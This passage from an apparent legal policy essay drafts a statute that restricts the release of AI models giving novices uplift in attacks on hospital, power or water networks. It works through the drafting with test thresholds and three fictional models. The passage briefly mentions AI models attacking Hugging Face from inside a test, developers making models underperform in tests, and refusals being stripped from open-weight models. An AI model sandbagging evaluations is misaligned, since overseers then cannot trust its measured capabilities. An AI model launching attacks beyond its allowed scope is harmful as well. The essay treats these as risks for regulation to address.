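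The filter should count the compute behind any earlier model that the developer built on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave out the compute behind existing open resources. That would spare small companies but reopen SB 53's gap for someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, because a system trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one area despite weak general scores. An agency with power to change the filter could set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on attack software.

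The sample clause would look much less like the law in *Johnson* if it named the harm and the attacker. The draft below covers only people without security training who try to disable a hospital, power or water network. A legislature worried about nerve agents should write a separate clause with a different test.

The word "causing" raised the question of what the model added. The draft therefore requires that novices using the model succeed in at least one attempt in ten and at least twice as often as they do without AI. Both conditions are needed. If novices without AI succeed once in 10,000 attempts, a model could double that rate and still help very little. If they already succeed in one attempt in eight, a useless model would meet the one-in-ten condition.

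The definition has to compare people using the model with people who have no AI, because a comparison with existing models would let the limit rise with each release. Suppose novices using the best public model succeed 5% of the time, and each new release multiplies that rate by 1.9. After four releases the rate is 65%, even though no single release has doubled it.

The word "capable" left the tools, budget and pass mark unspecified, so competent testers could disagree. An agency should set these by rule, under an express delegation, so that a court reviews its choices for reasonableness. Maldonado would give a similar job to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and have it update the definition regularly. The agency should be able to widen the definition as well as narrow it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could only raise the thresholds, so it could drop models that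 had become harmless but never add a cheap model that had become dangerous.

Arnold and Bernardo note that legislators resist such powers because they fear an agency will extend the law far beyond its original aim. They suggest a purpose clause that limits future updates. In the draft, the statutory description of the danger sets that limit, because the agency may change its tests for the danger but not the description itself.

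The law also needs to specify how thorough testing must be, or a developer could pass by testing poorly. The draft's standard, "best available," resembles phrases that courts have applied to technology in pollution cases for decades. The draft also requires testers to disregard refusals, so a judge doesn't have to decide whether they count.

An authorization element, like the one in Connecticut's law, belongs in the ban on release, where it separates customers who should have the model from those who should not. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* shows why this matters with the example of Hugging Face's staff, who had to use an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in because commercial models refused to help them.

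The definition should refer to access without the owner's permission and avoid the older phrase "exceeds authorized access". The Supreme Court had to narrow that phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who took money to search a licence plate database.

A presumption settles close cases in a civil suit, as in European law. Unlike the Act's procedure for models above the compute threshold, the draft lets the developer rebut the presumption at any time, so better evidence can change a model's classification. The draft also requires written notice before any penalty for release. This prevents what happened to Wu and Wei, whom the government prosecuted based on an official finding made after their exports. Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer must report 30 days before release to give the agency time to act.

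Criminal penalties need a scienter requirement, and the presumption cannot apply to them. The law should also include a clause that keeps the rest of it in force if a court strikes down one part. If judges rejected the ban on release, for example, developers would still have to test and report.

### The draft

> (a) A developer must test an AI model and report to the Agency at least 30 days before releasing it if its training used over 10²⁶ operations, including those used to train any model it builds on.
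>
> (b) A model is "restricted" if people without security training can use it to disable a hospital, power or water network in at least one attempt in ten, and at least twice as often as without AI.
>
> (c) The Agency shall set the test by rule, including its tools, budget and pass mark, and may update the test and the threshold in (a). Testers must use the best available methods and disregard refusals.
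>
> (d) A model that reaches the pass mark is presumed restricted unless its developer proves otherwise.
>
> (e) After written notice from the Agency, a developer may supply a restricted model only for testing networks with their owners' permission.
>
> (f) A developer may not design a model to underperform in tests, or hide that a model does so.
>
> (g) Violations carry civil penalties. Knowing violations are crimes, and the presumption in (d) does not apply when prosecuting them.
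>
> (h) If any part is invalid, the rest remains in force.

### Three models

Suppose the agency's rule calls for 100 attempts on simulated networks by volunteers without security training, each limited to 50 million tokens. Without AI, such volunteers succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts. The agency sets the threshold at 15 successes, above the statutory one in ten, to allow for luck. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would reach 15 about 7% of the time.

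| Fictional model | Training compute | Agency's test | Developer's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 6 × 10²⁶ | 62 of 100 | 58 of 100 | Restricted |
| Wren | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Not restricted |
| Plover | 3 × 10²⁶ | 17 of 100 | 6 of 100 | Disputed |

Heron's developer has little to dispute. Heron scored above the pass mark in the developer's own test, and volunteers using the model succeed about 20 times as often as those without AI. Paragraph (c) excludes the argument that the public version refuses to attack hospitals. After the notice, the developer can still sell Heron to a security firm that a hospital has hired. If it publishes the weights anyway, its own report to the agency will be strong evidence that it acted knowingly.

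Wren passes the compute filter, so its developer has to run the test and wait 30 days. The 95% interval for the agency's result runs from about 2% to just under 10%, so the whole range is below the statutory limit. The filter flagged a harmless model, but this led only to one test and a month's delay. If the law had banned every model that passes the filter, Wren would have stayed off the market.

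The draft settles only part of Plover, the hard case. If the two tests were equivalent, a gap as large as 17 against 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the tests probably differed in some way. Suppose the agency recruited engineering students and the developer recruited office workers. Neither group had security training, and the agency's rule didn't specify who should take part.

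The dispute then depends on what "people without security training" means in paragraph (b). The agency has express power to set the test but not to define that phrase, so a judge would decide its meaning independently. If the judge thinks the words refer to the general public, the office workers are the better sample and the developer will probably rebut the presumption. If the judge thinks Congress was worried about the novices most likely to attempt an attack, the students are the better sample. If the evidence is evenly balanced after that, the presumption holds and the model is restricted.

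A prosecution over Plover would probably fail. The jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the model was restricted, despite conflicting results from two tests. Prosecutors would also have to show that the developer knew the model was restricted. The notice proves that the developer had heard the agency's opinion, but the developer could have honestly believed its own result. Releasing the model after notice could still bring a penalty in a civil suit.

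The agency could prevent another such dispute by adding recruitment to its rule. Before applying the new rule to Plover's earlier test, it would have to give the developer a fair chance to respond. It would also have to explain why students or office workers can represent the people the statute describes.

### What stays uncertain

The numbers in paragraph (b) are policy choices. A court can enforce them even if they are arbitrary, but better drafting cannot make them right. No study shows that one attempt in ten is the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and a legislature could reasonably choose one in a hundred for a hospital. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide them in two.

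AISI's tests showed that a model's performance on simulated networks is a weak guide to its performance on real ones, and paragraph (b) concerns real ones. A developer could accept the score and still argue that a defended hospital would have stopped every attempt. The agency would need evidence that the score predicts success against real networks, perhaps from authorised attacks on working ones, but few power grid owners will agree to such attacks.

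Trials with people are also slow. The laboratory study of novices in biology took eight weeks, but the draft gives the agency 30 days to respond to a report. The agency would be tempted to replace volunteers with a faster, cheaper test of a model attacking alone. That test would be another proxy, and its results could diverge from how much a model helps people, because the model that attacks well unaided is not always the one that helps a beginner most.

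The comparison with people who have no AI also has a drawback. Once someone has published the weights of an equally capable model, restricting the next one protects hospitals very little, yet the draft would still restrict it. A legislature could let the agency lift a restriction in that situation, but developers would then benefit from a rival's reckless release.

The clause regulates release, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face from inside a company's own test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules for companies are better suited to that risk. Paragraph (a) might also miss a small model that a developer trained on a restricted model's answers, because a court might not accept that the small model "builds on" the large one.

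The ban on publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint, though the fixed test and pass mark should help the government. Appeals courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech.
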